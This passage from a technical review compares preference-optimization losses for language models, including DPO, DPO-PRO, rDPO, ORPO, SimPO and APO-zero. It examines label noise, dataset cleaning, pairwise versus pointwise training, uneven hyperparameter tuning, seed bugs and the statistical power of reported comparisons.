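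The setting ρ controls how much error to allow for. The worst p always lies in the direction that contradicts the model's current ranking, so it has a simple formula and training needs almost no extra computation. When p doesn't need to be clipped to stay between 0 and 1, the loss is the DPO loss for q plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A. DPO's loss is lowest when the margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO lowers the 70% to 55.5% once the model favors A, which reduces the best margin to 0.22. If between about 35% and 65% of annotators prefer A, the best margin is exactly zero, so DPO-PRO treats the pair as a tie. When a pair has only a single yes-or-no label, the recorded preference is 0% or 100%, the penalty disappears, and the loss is ordinary DPO. Most existing datasets have such labels, so DPO-PRO offers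 no protection on them unless developers first replace the labels with probabilities.

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback. They took the true preferences from a reward model and mixed in 30% or 60% of the opposite preference. The table shows win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, first according to the same reward model and then according to GPT-4o mini.

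| Objective | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level when the reward model is the judge, but in their figures both DPO and Dr. DPO beat it at 30% noise, the level closest to estimates for real datasets. DPO-PRO leads under both judges only at 60% noise, where the training preferences are the reverse of the true ones. At that level, all the training preferences lie between 40% and 60%, so with ρ = 0.1 the best margin is zero for every pair. DPO-PRO probably wins there because it learns less from misleading data.

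In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for deciding which mothers should receive calls from a health program in India. With 30% label noise, the win rate was 63.9% for DPO-PRO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. Without noise, DPO-PRO scored 35.3% and Dr. DPO 40.0%. It is hard to see why wrong labels would nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so the measurement itself may be very noisy.

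### Cleaning the data

Developers can clean the dataset before training instead of changing the loss. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods use GPT-4o or reward models to judge which response is better, then remove or flip the labels that don't match. Others select pairs by the complexity or variety of the prompts, or by how much a prompt helps a model predict the response.

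For each dataset, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with SFT and then DPO, and a separate reward model scored the result. The table shows the average reward for some of the methods. "Vote" means that more than half of a committee of six reward models disagreed with the label, and "reward gap" uses reward models trained on the dataset itself.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
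|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote was the only one of the 13 methods that raised the average reward on all four datasets. Across the five methods that Yeh and Li tested in both forms, removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. To find out why, they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Both responses tended to be generic or made up, so flipping the label didn't help. Some of the flagged labels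 were already correct.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the models trained on cleaned data with those trained on the original data, using 200 prompts per dataset. These results look better for cleaning, but ties count as wins, so even a useless method could score above 50%.

The benefit of voting carried over to other objectives. Removing the flagged pairs raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of objective and dataset. With DPO on five different base models, removing them raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases, including every case on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the changes were small, and some were increases and others decreases.

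These datasets have no verified labels, so the share of removed pairs that were mislabeled is unknown. The evaluation may also be biased toward the method, because a committee of reward models selected the data and another reward model scored the outcome. If reward models all favor responses that some people don't, voting removes those people's honest preferences along with the mistakes.

### Are hard pairs noise or signal?

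Most filters remove pairs whose responses are similar in quality. These pairs are mislabeled more often, and their labels would carry little information even without careless errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries about a hundred times as much information, by the standard information-theoretic measure, when the rewards differ by 3 as when they differ by 0.2. Removing close pairs should therefore do little harm, provided they are hard to judge because the responses are similar in quality and not because the model has yet to learn the subject.

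Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to whole prompts. They sample five responses from the model, use a reward model to predict the preference between each pair, and compute the variance of these predictions. The variance is near zero if all the responses are about equally good, because every prediction is then near 50%, and it can be at most 0.25.

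Guo and colleagues' proof that low variance implies a small DPO gradient has a gap when the labels come from outside the model. At the start of training, the model's implied preferences are all 50%, so their variance is zero, yet DPO's gradient usually isn't. The support for the method therefore comes from experiments. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on half of the UltraFeedback prompts, with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as winner and loser. The length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 36.2% for the high-variance half, 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the low-variance half.

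With UltraFeedback's original responses and labels, training on the tenth of prompts with the highest variance gave 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. Shorter training could explain part of the difference. The small run lasted fewer than 400 steps, while Guo and colleagues scored the full run only every 2,000 steps, so they never compared the two at the same length.

Pang and colleagues argue for keeping the close pairs but using them for SFT, as their MixDPO method does. Its large gain on AlpacaEval 2 didn't carry over to Arena-Hard, where a Llama 3 8B model scored 16.6% with MixDPO and 20.4% with DPO. The results also depend heavily on how many pairs go to SFT. The AlpacaEval score fell from 14.4% with 7,387 pairs in the SFT stage to 6.5% with 18,653, which is below plain DPO's score, and to 3.8% with 30,653. So a small amount of SFT on close pairs can help on one benchmark,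 but this is weak evidence that close pairs are valuable in general. SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that discards difficult pairs, scored about the same as DPO on both benchmarks.

A pair's value also depends on the model. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured each pair's influence by how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on a set of held-out pairs, then split the data into thirds by influence and continued training on each. Training on the low-influence third made held-out rankings worse. The high-influence third improved them at first but then led to overfitting, and only the middle third gave steady improvement.

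Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two faster measures, which took five minutes. One is the pair's DPO margin. The other is how much lower its loss is under a copy of the model trained on the held-out data. They keep pairs in the middle range on both measures. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model after DPO on UltraFeedback.

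| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 77.6% | 61.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| 64% with the highest reward-model scores | 82.7% | 64.2% |
| 64% selected by the two measures | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| The 36% left out | 64.3% | 54.8% |

The excluded pairs still contained some useful information, since models trained on them alone beat the SFT model in 11 of 12 comparisons across two models, two objectives and three tests. But adding them to the selected pairs made the results worse. A filter can therefore improve training even when it removes useful information, if the pairs it removes are on balance less useful than the rest.

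### From artificial flips to real errors

rDPO's near-perfect recovery from 40% artificial flips hasn't carried over reliably to real labels. Chowdhury and colleagues found a moderate gain on HH-RLHF, but when Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B on the same dataset without cleaning, the average reward was 4.24 with rDPO and 6.00 with DPO. rDPO also scored lower on the other three datasets. Even after majority-vote cleaning, it remained below DPO on the uncleaned data in all four cases. Poor settings may explain part of the difference, but a method that protects against real noise should do better than this.

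Artificial flips usually affect every pair with the same probability, whereas real errors are concentrated in close pairs and poor prompts. Suppose 25% of labels are wrong overall, with an error rate of 45% on half of the pairs and 5% on the other half. rDPO with ε = 0.25 matches the average error rate but undercorrects the unreliable half, where the average loss is lowest at a margin of only 0.41. It overcorrects the reliable half, where the average loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Cleaning doesn't require a single error rate for the whole dataset, and the evidence for it comes from real labels.

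## Which objective scores highest when all are tuned alike?

Poor settings may have lowered rDPO's score on real labels, and they may also have lowered DPO's score in most reports that a new objective beats it. SimPO, ORPO and KTO all scored higher than DPO in the papers that introduced them, but the researchers who proposed each objective had also trained the DPO models.

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, four objectives invented by others. They used them to train Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback from three starting points: the base model, the base model after SFT on UltraChat (about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo), and Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. They then tested the trained models on 13 benchmarks, including MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions on a scale of 0 to 10.

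| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| After SFT on UltraChat | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Mistral's instruction-tuned release | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other objectives, but on MT-Bench the highest-scoring objective is different for each starting model, and KTO scores highest only when starting from the base model. On GSM8K, starting from the instruction-tuned release, KTO scored 38.3%, just behind CPO at 38.5%, while DPO scored 33.6%.

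### How a comparison can create a winner

In these tests, the starting model mattered more than the objective. After SFT, the four objectives scored within 0.6 points of each other. Skipping SFT lowered IPO's score by 3.07 points and DPO's by 1.83, but KTO's by only 0.55 and CPO's by 0.34. CPO's own SFT term may partly replace the missing stage, though KTO has no such term. Comparing the objectives only on the base model would make KTO and CPO look far better than DPO.

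A comparison can also put ORPO at a disadvantage by leaving out a separate SFT stage. A researcher might reasonably do this, since ORPO is meant not to need one. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training. ORPO trained in one stage from the base model scored 14.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while DPO trained from an SFT model scored 23.4%. When they ran SFT first and then trained on ORPO's preference term alone, its score rose to 24.1%. The same change raised ASFT's score only from 14.5% to 16.4%. ORPO scored 13.4% when its loss kept the SFT term after a separate SFT stage, perhaps because that term kept training the model to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred responses.

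The amount of SFT data can change how the objectives rank. When the SFT stage used only 3% of UltraChat, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. With more than 5%, the pairwise objectives generally did better than the pointwise ones. At 10%, every objective reached at least 95% of its score with the full dataset.

Unequal tuning can also make one objective look better than another, for the same reason that picking the best checkpoint inflates a score. If two objectives are equally good and each score has an error of one point, reporting the best of 24 settings for one and a single setting for the other makes the first look about 1.9 points better on average. The bias is larger when the settings themselves affect performance. On a summarisation task, adding and tuning a β parameter raised the win rate by 43.4 points for ASFT and 7.0 points for ORPO.

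### One pipeline for eight objectives

Gorbatovski and colleagues (ICML 2026) tried to remove these differences. They trained every model for one epoch of SFT and then one epoch of preference training. They compared four pairwise objectives (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term, but its separate targets usually dominate the loss.

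To fit ORPO and ASFT into this pipeline, they dropped the SFT terms and added a β to what was left. If o is the log-odds of a response's average probability per token, the new losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}^{\beta}=-\log\sigma(\beta o_w-\beta o_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}^{\beta}=-\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l)$$

With β = 1, ASFT's preference term already contains an SFT loss on the winner, so ASFT keeps that loss even when the separate SFT terms are dropped. If p_w and p_l are the per-token probabilities of the winner and loser, ORPO's remaining loss equals ASFT's plus log[p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w)], where the log term is never positive. For the earlier example of a winner with p = 0.449 and a loser with p = 0.368, ASFT's loss is 1.26 and ORPO's is 0.54. The two losses now use the same scores and differ only in whether they subtract the loser's score from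 the winner's, so comparing them isolates the effect of pairwise versus pointwise training.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the search over β and learning rates covered 7 settings for SimPO, 18 each for DPO and IPO, 24 each for ORPO, ASFT and Cal-DPO, 28 for APO-zero and 36 for NCA. SimPO had the fewest because the researchers relied on settings that Meng and colleagues had recommended for the same data and model size. The pointwise objectives had at least as many chances to score well by luck as the pairwise ones, so uneven searching is unlikely to explain a pairwise lead.

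A bigger concern is that several of the best settings were at the edge of the grid. For the 8B model, APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tested, 3 × 10⁻⁷, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 10⁻⁶. Any of them might have scored higher outside the range tested.

### The scores

Gorbatovski and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the resulting models' summaries with reference summaries for 500 posts. For general instruction-following, they trained Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback. For mathematics, they trained Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions and averaged the scores on six benchmarks with known answers. The table shows the best result for each objective, in percent. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled, and Arena-Hard confidence intervals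 are in brackets.

| Objective | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 (2.1–3.2) | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) | 32.8 |
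| APO-zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) | 30.8 |

On summaries, seven of the eight objectives finished within 2.4 points of each other, and ASFT was slightly behind. A 91% win rate on 500 posts has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, so the order among those seven means little.

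The results for the 3B model on general instructions were mixed. AlpacaEval scores ranged only from 10.3% to 11.4%, with standard deviations of about half a point. On Arena-Hard, the pairwise objectives scored 6.4% to 6.8% and the pointwise ones 4.8% to 6.0%, with overlapping intervals.

With the 8B model, the pairwise objectives clearly outscored the pointwise ones. The lowest pairwise score on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.6 points above the highest pointwise score, and the standard deviations were only 0.7 to 0.8. The separation was less sharp on Arena-Hard, where APO-zero's interval overlaps those of DPO and IPO. The gap also doesn't depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. When Kimi K2.5 judged MT-Bench, the pairwise objectives scored from 5.22 to 5.52 and the pointwise ones from 4.96 to 5.16.

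The pairwise objectives' advantage also doesn't depend on a single lucky setting. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best settings for each objective, every pairwise objective still scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than every pointwise one. But ORPO lost its narrow lead, averaging 25.7%, compared with 27.1% for IPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 26.2% for DPO.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise objective again beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 with 24.5%, and SimPO led on Arena-Hard with 22.3%. On Llama 8B, ORPO and SimPO had led. On the math benchmarks, DPO had the highest average at both sizes, though ORPO nearly matched it at 14B. These results therefore give no reason to prefer one of the four pairwise objectives in general.

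The math results depend on model size in the same way. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the scores of the pairwise and pointwise objectives overlapped, and two pointwise objectives, Cal-DPO and ASFT, scored higher than the pairwise SimPO. With the 14B model, all four pairwise objectives scored higher than the pointwise ones, by an average of 1.5 points. The lead was most consistent on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, where the pairwise objectives scored from 54.2% to 55.0% and the pointwise ones from 50.3% to 51.2%. It didn't come from GSM8K, where Cal-DPO had the best score, 87.6%.

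The best evidence that the pairwise form matters comes from comparisons that keep the score fixed. ORPO beat ASFT by 7.4 points on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with the 8B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other scores, one from AlphaPO, which reshapes the probability per token, and one from a version of DPO based on a different divergence. The pairwise loss won in all four comparisons. With the 14B model, it led by 2.4 points using AlphaPO's score and 0.9 using the other. With the 7B model, it led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, which is within the measured variation. The choice between log-ratios and log-odds for the score made no consistent difference.

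A difference in scores between DPO and APO-zero is harder to interpret. APO-zero treats the responses separately, but its gradient also saturates differently from DPO's, and either property could explain the difference.

### What a p-value of 0.014 means here

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the difference between the groups by splitting the eight objectives into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. The p-value is the share of splits in which the first group leads by at least as much as it does in the real split. On the 8B model, it was 0.014 for every measure.

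The p-value of 0.014 is 1/70, the smallest the test can return, and it occurs whenever all four pairwise objectives score higher than all four pointwise ones, regardless of the size of the gap. With the 3B model, the p-value was also 0.014 for Arena-Hard and for the raw AlpacaEval win rate, but it was 0.057 for the length-controlled win rate and 0.443 for MT-Bench.

The test treats the eight scores as fixed, so it doesn't account for how much they would change if the models were retrained. Each point in the Llama grids is a single run. The math results are averages over four seeds, but the untouched base model's scores also vary across those seeds, so the seeds seem to affect answer sampling rather than training. The full separation also appears on Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, which is therefore more persuasive than the p-value.

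Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran a much larger experiment, with 17 algorithms and about 3,500 training runs across several tasks, reward models and settings. They used only one model size, so their results can't show whether the gap between pairwise and pointwise objectives appears only in larger models.

### Why might pairwise losses do better?

Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the gap to the average score that a model gives to the responses to a prompt, which they call the prompt's bias. Training can improve the ranking by changing the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, but moving both scores up or down together does not improve it.

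A pairwise loss always pushes the winner's score up as hard as it pushes the loser's down, but a pointwise loss usually doesn't. Suppose β = 1 and ASFT's scores are 3 for the winner and 1 for the loser. ASFT then raises the winner with a weight of 1 − σ(3) = 0.05 and lowers the loser with a weight of σ(1) = 0.73. A pairwise loss with the same gap of 2 would push each response with a weight of 0.12. If the scores were 1 and −1 instead, ASFT would push each with a weight of 0.27, leaving their average unchanged. So much of ASFT's gradient can go toward bringing the average to zero, even when the pair is already in the right order.

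In their account, this extra work uses capacity that the model could have applied to harder pairs. On an easy task, the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it can't learn the difficult pairs anyway. The objectives should therefore differ in score only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The freedom that helps pairwise losses here also lets them make both responses less likely, so preventing likelihood displacement may worsen the ranking.

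A test of this idea used an artificial problem with 2,000 prompts. Each prompt was a single number with two responses of known quality, and for about half of the prompts, 0.9 was added to the quality of both responses. Tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units were then trained, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. Without the added constant, all the objectives ranked responses equally well. With it, pairwise objectives ranked them clearly better than pointwise ones in networks with three hidden units, but there was little difference with one unit and almost none with more than four. Pointwise training removed more of the prompt bias.

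The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but its design favors pairwise losses. The network receives the response's quality, including the added constant, as one of its inputs. A network that returned this input unchanged would rank every pair correctly, but a pointwise loss also requires the network to learn which prompts have the constant and subtract it.

The evidence from language models is weaker. In the 8B models, a larger share of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the account predicts. The results for the 3B models were mixed. The evidence is also correlational, because Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't remove the prompt bias from a language model to see whether the gap closed. They also had no separate measure of task difficulty, so they labeled tasks easy, intermediate or hard partly by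 whether the objectives differed.

The prompt-bias account also fits ASFT better than APO-zero and NCA. ASFT's scores depend on how predictable a response is, so they differ between prompts from the start. The other two use log-ratios, which all start at zero. APO-zero's best β for the 8B model was only 0.003. If the winner's log-ratio is 0 and the loser's is −100, their scores are 0 and −0.3, and the upward push on the winner still differs from the downward push on the loser by only about 2%. Log-ratios would have to reach several hundred before much of APO-zero's update went into moving the average. NCA's best β was a tenth of APO-zero's. Something other than prompt bias may therefore explain part of the deficit for these two objectives.

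### Why did APO-zero win elsewhere?

APO-zero had the highest average scores when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on the CLAIR revisions, and Hugging Face chose it for SmolLM3. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between objectives at that size, so that choice hardly conflicts with their results. The disagreement between the two studies of 8B models is sharper:

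| | D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, CLAIR data | Gorbatovski and colleagues, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 8B Instruct, already trained on preferences | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on UltraChat |
| Winners | GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of the model's own answers | responses in UltraFeedback |
| β and learning rate | 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for all | tuned for each objective |
| Epochs | 18 | 1 |
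| Main tests | two versions of MixEval-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard |
| APO-zero's lead over DPO, in points | +4.6 and +1.6 | −3.7 and −1.7 |

The best-tested explanation is the difference in data. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues changed the preference pairs but kept the model, settings and benchmarks fixed, APO-zero's lead disappeared. With pairs taken directly from UltraFeedback, APO-zero averaged 1.3 points below DPO on the June version of MixEval-Hard and 1.6 below on the August version. With on-policy pairs, it was about half a point behind. The two studies therefore agree when their data are similar.

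It is less clear which property of the data matters. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' rule for choosing a variant implies that APO-zero should have done badly on UltraFeedback, because the winners were often worse than their strong Llama's own responses. The SFT model in the later study was much weaker, with an AlpacaEval score of 10.3%, and APO-zero still lost even though many of the same winners were probably better than that model's own responses. How closely the winner and loser resemble each other in the CLAIR pairs may matter more than the quality of the winner.

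The type of benchmark probably isn't the main reason. In the later study, APO-zero trailed DPO on the judged benchmarks and also on the math ones, where the gap was 2.0 points with the 14B model and 1.8 with the 7B.

Neither study separated the effects of tuning and training length. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO worked best on their 8B model with β = 0.003 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a β about 33 times as large and a learning rate a fifth as high, so DPO may have been at a disadvantage on the CLAIR pairs. Their learning rate was lower than any that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and APO-zero did best at the lowest rate in that later study. Tuning both DPO and APO-zero on the CLAIR pairs, with a grid that extends to lower learning rates, would show how much of APO-zero's lead came from the data.

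## Do the results hold across random seeds, model sizes and tests?

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained each model once per setting, so another seed could change the order of objectives with similar results. Li tested how reliable such rankings are using about 240 training runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs were short, and the whole study took about 235 GPU-hours, which Li estimates cost roughly $705.

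All training used GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at these problems, while SFT trained the models on the dataset's correct solutions. The main test was GSM8K's separate set of 1,319 problems.

### The ranking changes with model size

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model answered correctly.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
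|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of the five at 1.5B and the best at 7B, while SFT went from best to worst. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking, although IPO beat KTO at both sizes. KTO, the only pointwise objective in the table, beat DPO at 1.5B but trailed all three pairwise objectives at 7B. This fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that the advantage of pairwise objectives appears in larger models.

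The 7B runs also used a different method, LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged, while the main runs on smaller models updated every weight. To check whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li trained 3B models both ways and found differences of at most 1.6 points. But two of the three LoRA scores match those from the first full-training runs to two decimal places, an unlikely coincidence that makes the check less convincing.

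Answer format matters more. The strict scoring rule used in the table accepts only a number that follows GSM8K's own answer marker. A flexible rule takes the last number in the response instead. At 7B, the two rules rank the models differently:

| 7B model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |

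Under the flexible rule, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. But this rule marks a correct answer wrong if the model keeps writing and mentions another number, which probably explains why SimPO lost almost five points under it. Both rules miss some correct answers, and SimPO and DPO each got about 85% under whichever rule scored it higher, so they were probably about equally good at 7B. The results support only the smaller claim that SimPO was far behind DPO at 1.5B under both rules and had roughly caught up at 7B.

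At 3B, even whether training helped depends on the scoring rule. The untrained model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. In the first set of runs, SFT raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. The corresponding DPO scores were 16.5% and 42.9%.

SimPO's poor results on the small models may also come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. SimPO averages log-probabilities per token, so with β = 0.1 the preferred response's average must exceed the rejected response's by 5 before the margin reaches γ. The preferred response's typical token would then be about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's. With β = 2, a difference of 0.25 is enough. With β = 0.1, every realistic pair keeps a gradient weight of about 0.6, so training keeps pushing the two responses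 apart even when the model already ranks them correctly.

### Other tests hardly separate the objectives

At 1.5B parameters, the GSM8K scores of five methods ranged from 38.7% for SimPO to 58.0% for a form of online reinforcement learning, a spread of 19.3 points. On MATH's 5,000 problems, the same methods scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, a spread of 0.54 points. SimPO rose from last place to second, but the new order means little because a score near 27% on 5,000 problems has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

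The results on general knowledge and common sense were just as uniform. Li averaged scores on three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). The trained 1.5B models scored within 0.47 points of one another and within 0.3 points of the untrained model. At 7B, the spread was 0.71 points.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. A simpler explanation is that brief training on grade-school math barely changed the models' other skills, whichever objective was used. Li doesn't report the model's MATH score before training, so it isn't clear that any of the five methods improved that score. Gorbatovski and colleagues used more varied math data and found differences between objectives on MATH500 with a 14B model.

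### When different seeds gave identical runs

In Li's first experiments, DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. This happened because PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, has its own seed that defaults to 0, and Li's code never passed it the run's seed. Every run therefore used the data in the same order, and nothing else in training was random because it started from existing weights.

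After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds. DPO now scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the original 51.2%. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, and its best new run was 2.3 points below the old score. All three original runs had used the same accidental data order, which happened to favor both objectives and made their results look stable. Li suspects that the same bug affects other studies.

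The table shows how much the 1.5B scores varied after the fix. The last column comes from a separate set of runs with five seeds per objective.

| Objective | Scores with three seeds | Reported spread | Usual estimate | Five-seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.0, 52.2, 52.5 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 48.2, 49.4, 49.6 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| KTO | 48.9, 51.3, 53.2 | 1.77 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
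| SimPO | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.12 |

The standard deviations reported for three seeds divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. This describes the spread of those three runs but underestimates how much future runs would vary. The five-seed figures use the usual estimate, which divides by one less than the number of runs.

Even the usual estimate of spread is very rough with three runs. DPO's 0.75 is compatible with a true spread from 0.4 to 4.7 points, so it doesn't contradict the 2.27 from five seeds. IPO varied about a third as much as DPO in both sets of runs, which is some evidence that IPO is steadier on this task.

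At 3B, DPO scored 16.5% with one seed and 12.4% with another. Li reports a standard deviation of 2.01 points and suggests that training may become less stable as models grow, but two runs can't show that. The usual sample formula gives 2.8 points, close to the 2.27 points across five seeds at 1.5B. The higher 3B score is identical to the one from before the fix, so it may not come from a new run. Li didn't repeat the 7B runs after the fix, so each 7B score in effect comes from a single data order.

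### Does any loss beat DPO?

Li's best-known result comes from the five-seed runs, which compared DPO with 19 other losses at 1.5B parameters. According to the abstract, none of them significantly outperformed DPO. The table shows nine of the 20 losses. The p-value is the probability of a difference from DPO at least as large as the one observed if the two losses were equally good.

| Loss | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO | p-value |
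|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.60 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | 1.80 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.75 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.58 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.57 | +1.7 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.11 | +0.7 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.13 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.12 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Each of the nineteen comparisons could produce a false positive, so Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. A p-value therefore had to be below 0.0026. Only SimPO's result met this threshold, and SimPO performed worse than DPO. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not statistically significant after the correction.

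Whether that counts against ORPO depends on how large a lead the experiment could have detected. The standard error of the difference between two five-run averages is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{5}+\frac{s_2^2}{5}}$$

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. If both are 2.27, as for DPO, the standard error is 1.44 points. With so few runs, a difference has to be about 4.3 standard errors to pass the corrected threshold, which is 6.2 points. A true lead of that size would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true lead would have to be almost 8 points.

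Li writes that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of 1 point or more. With these deviations, the chance of detecting a true 1-point lead is below 1%, and raising it to 80% would take about 150 seeds per loss. The corrected confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether ORPO is slightly worse than DPO on this task or much better.

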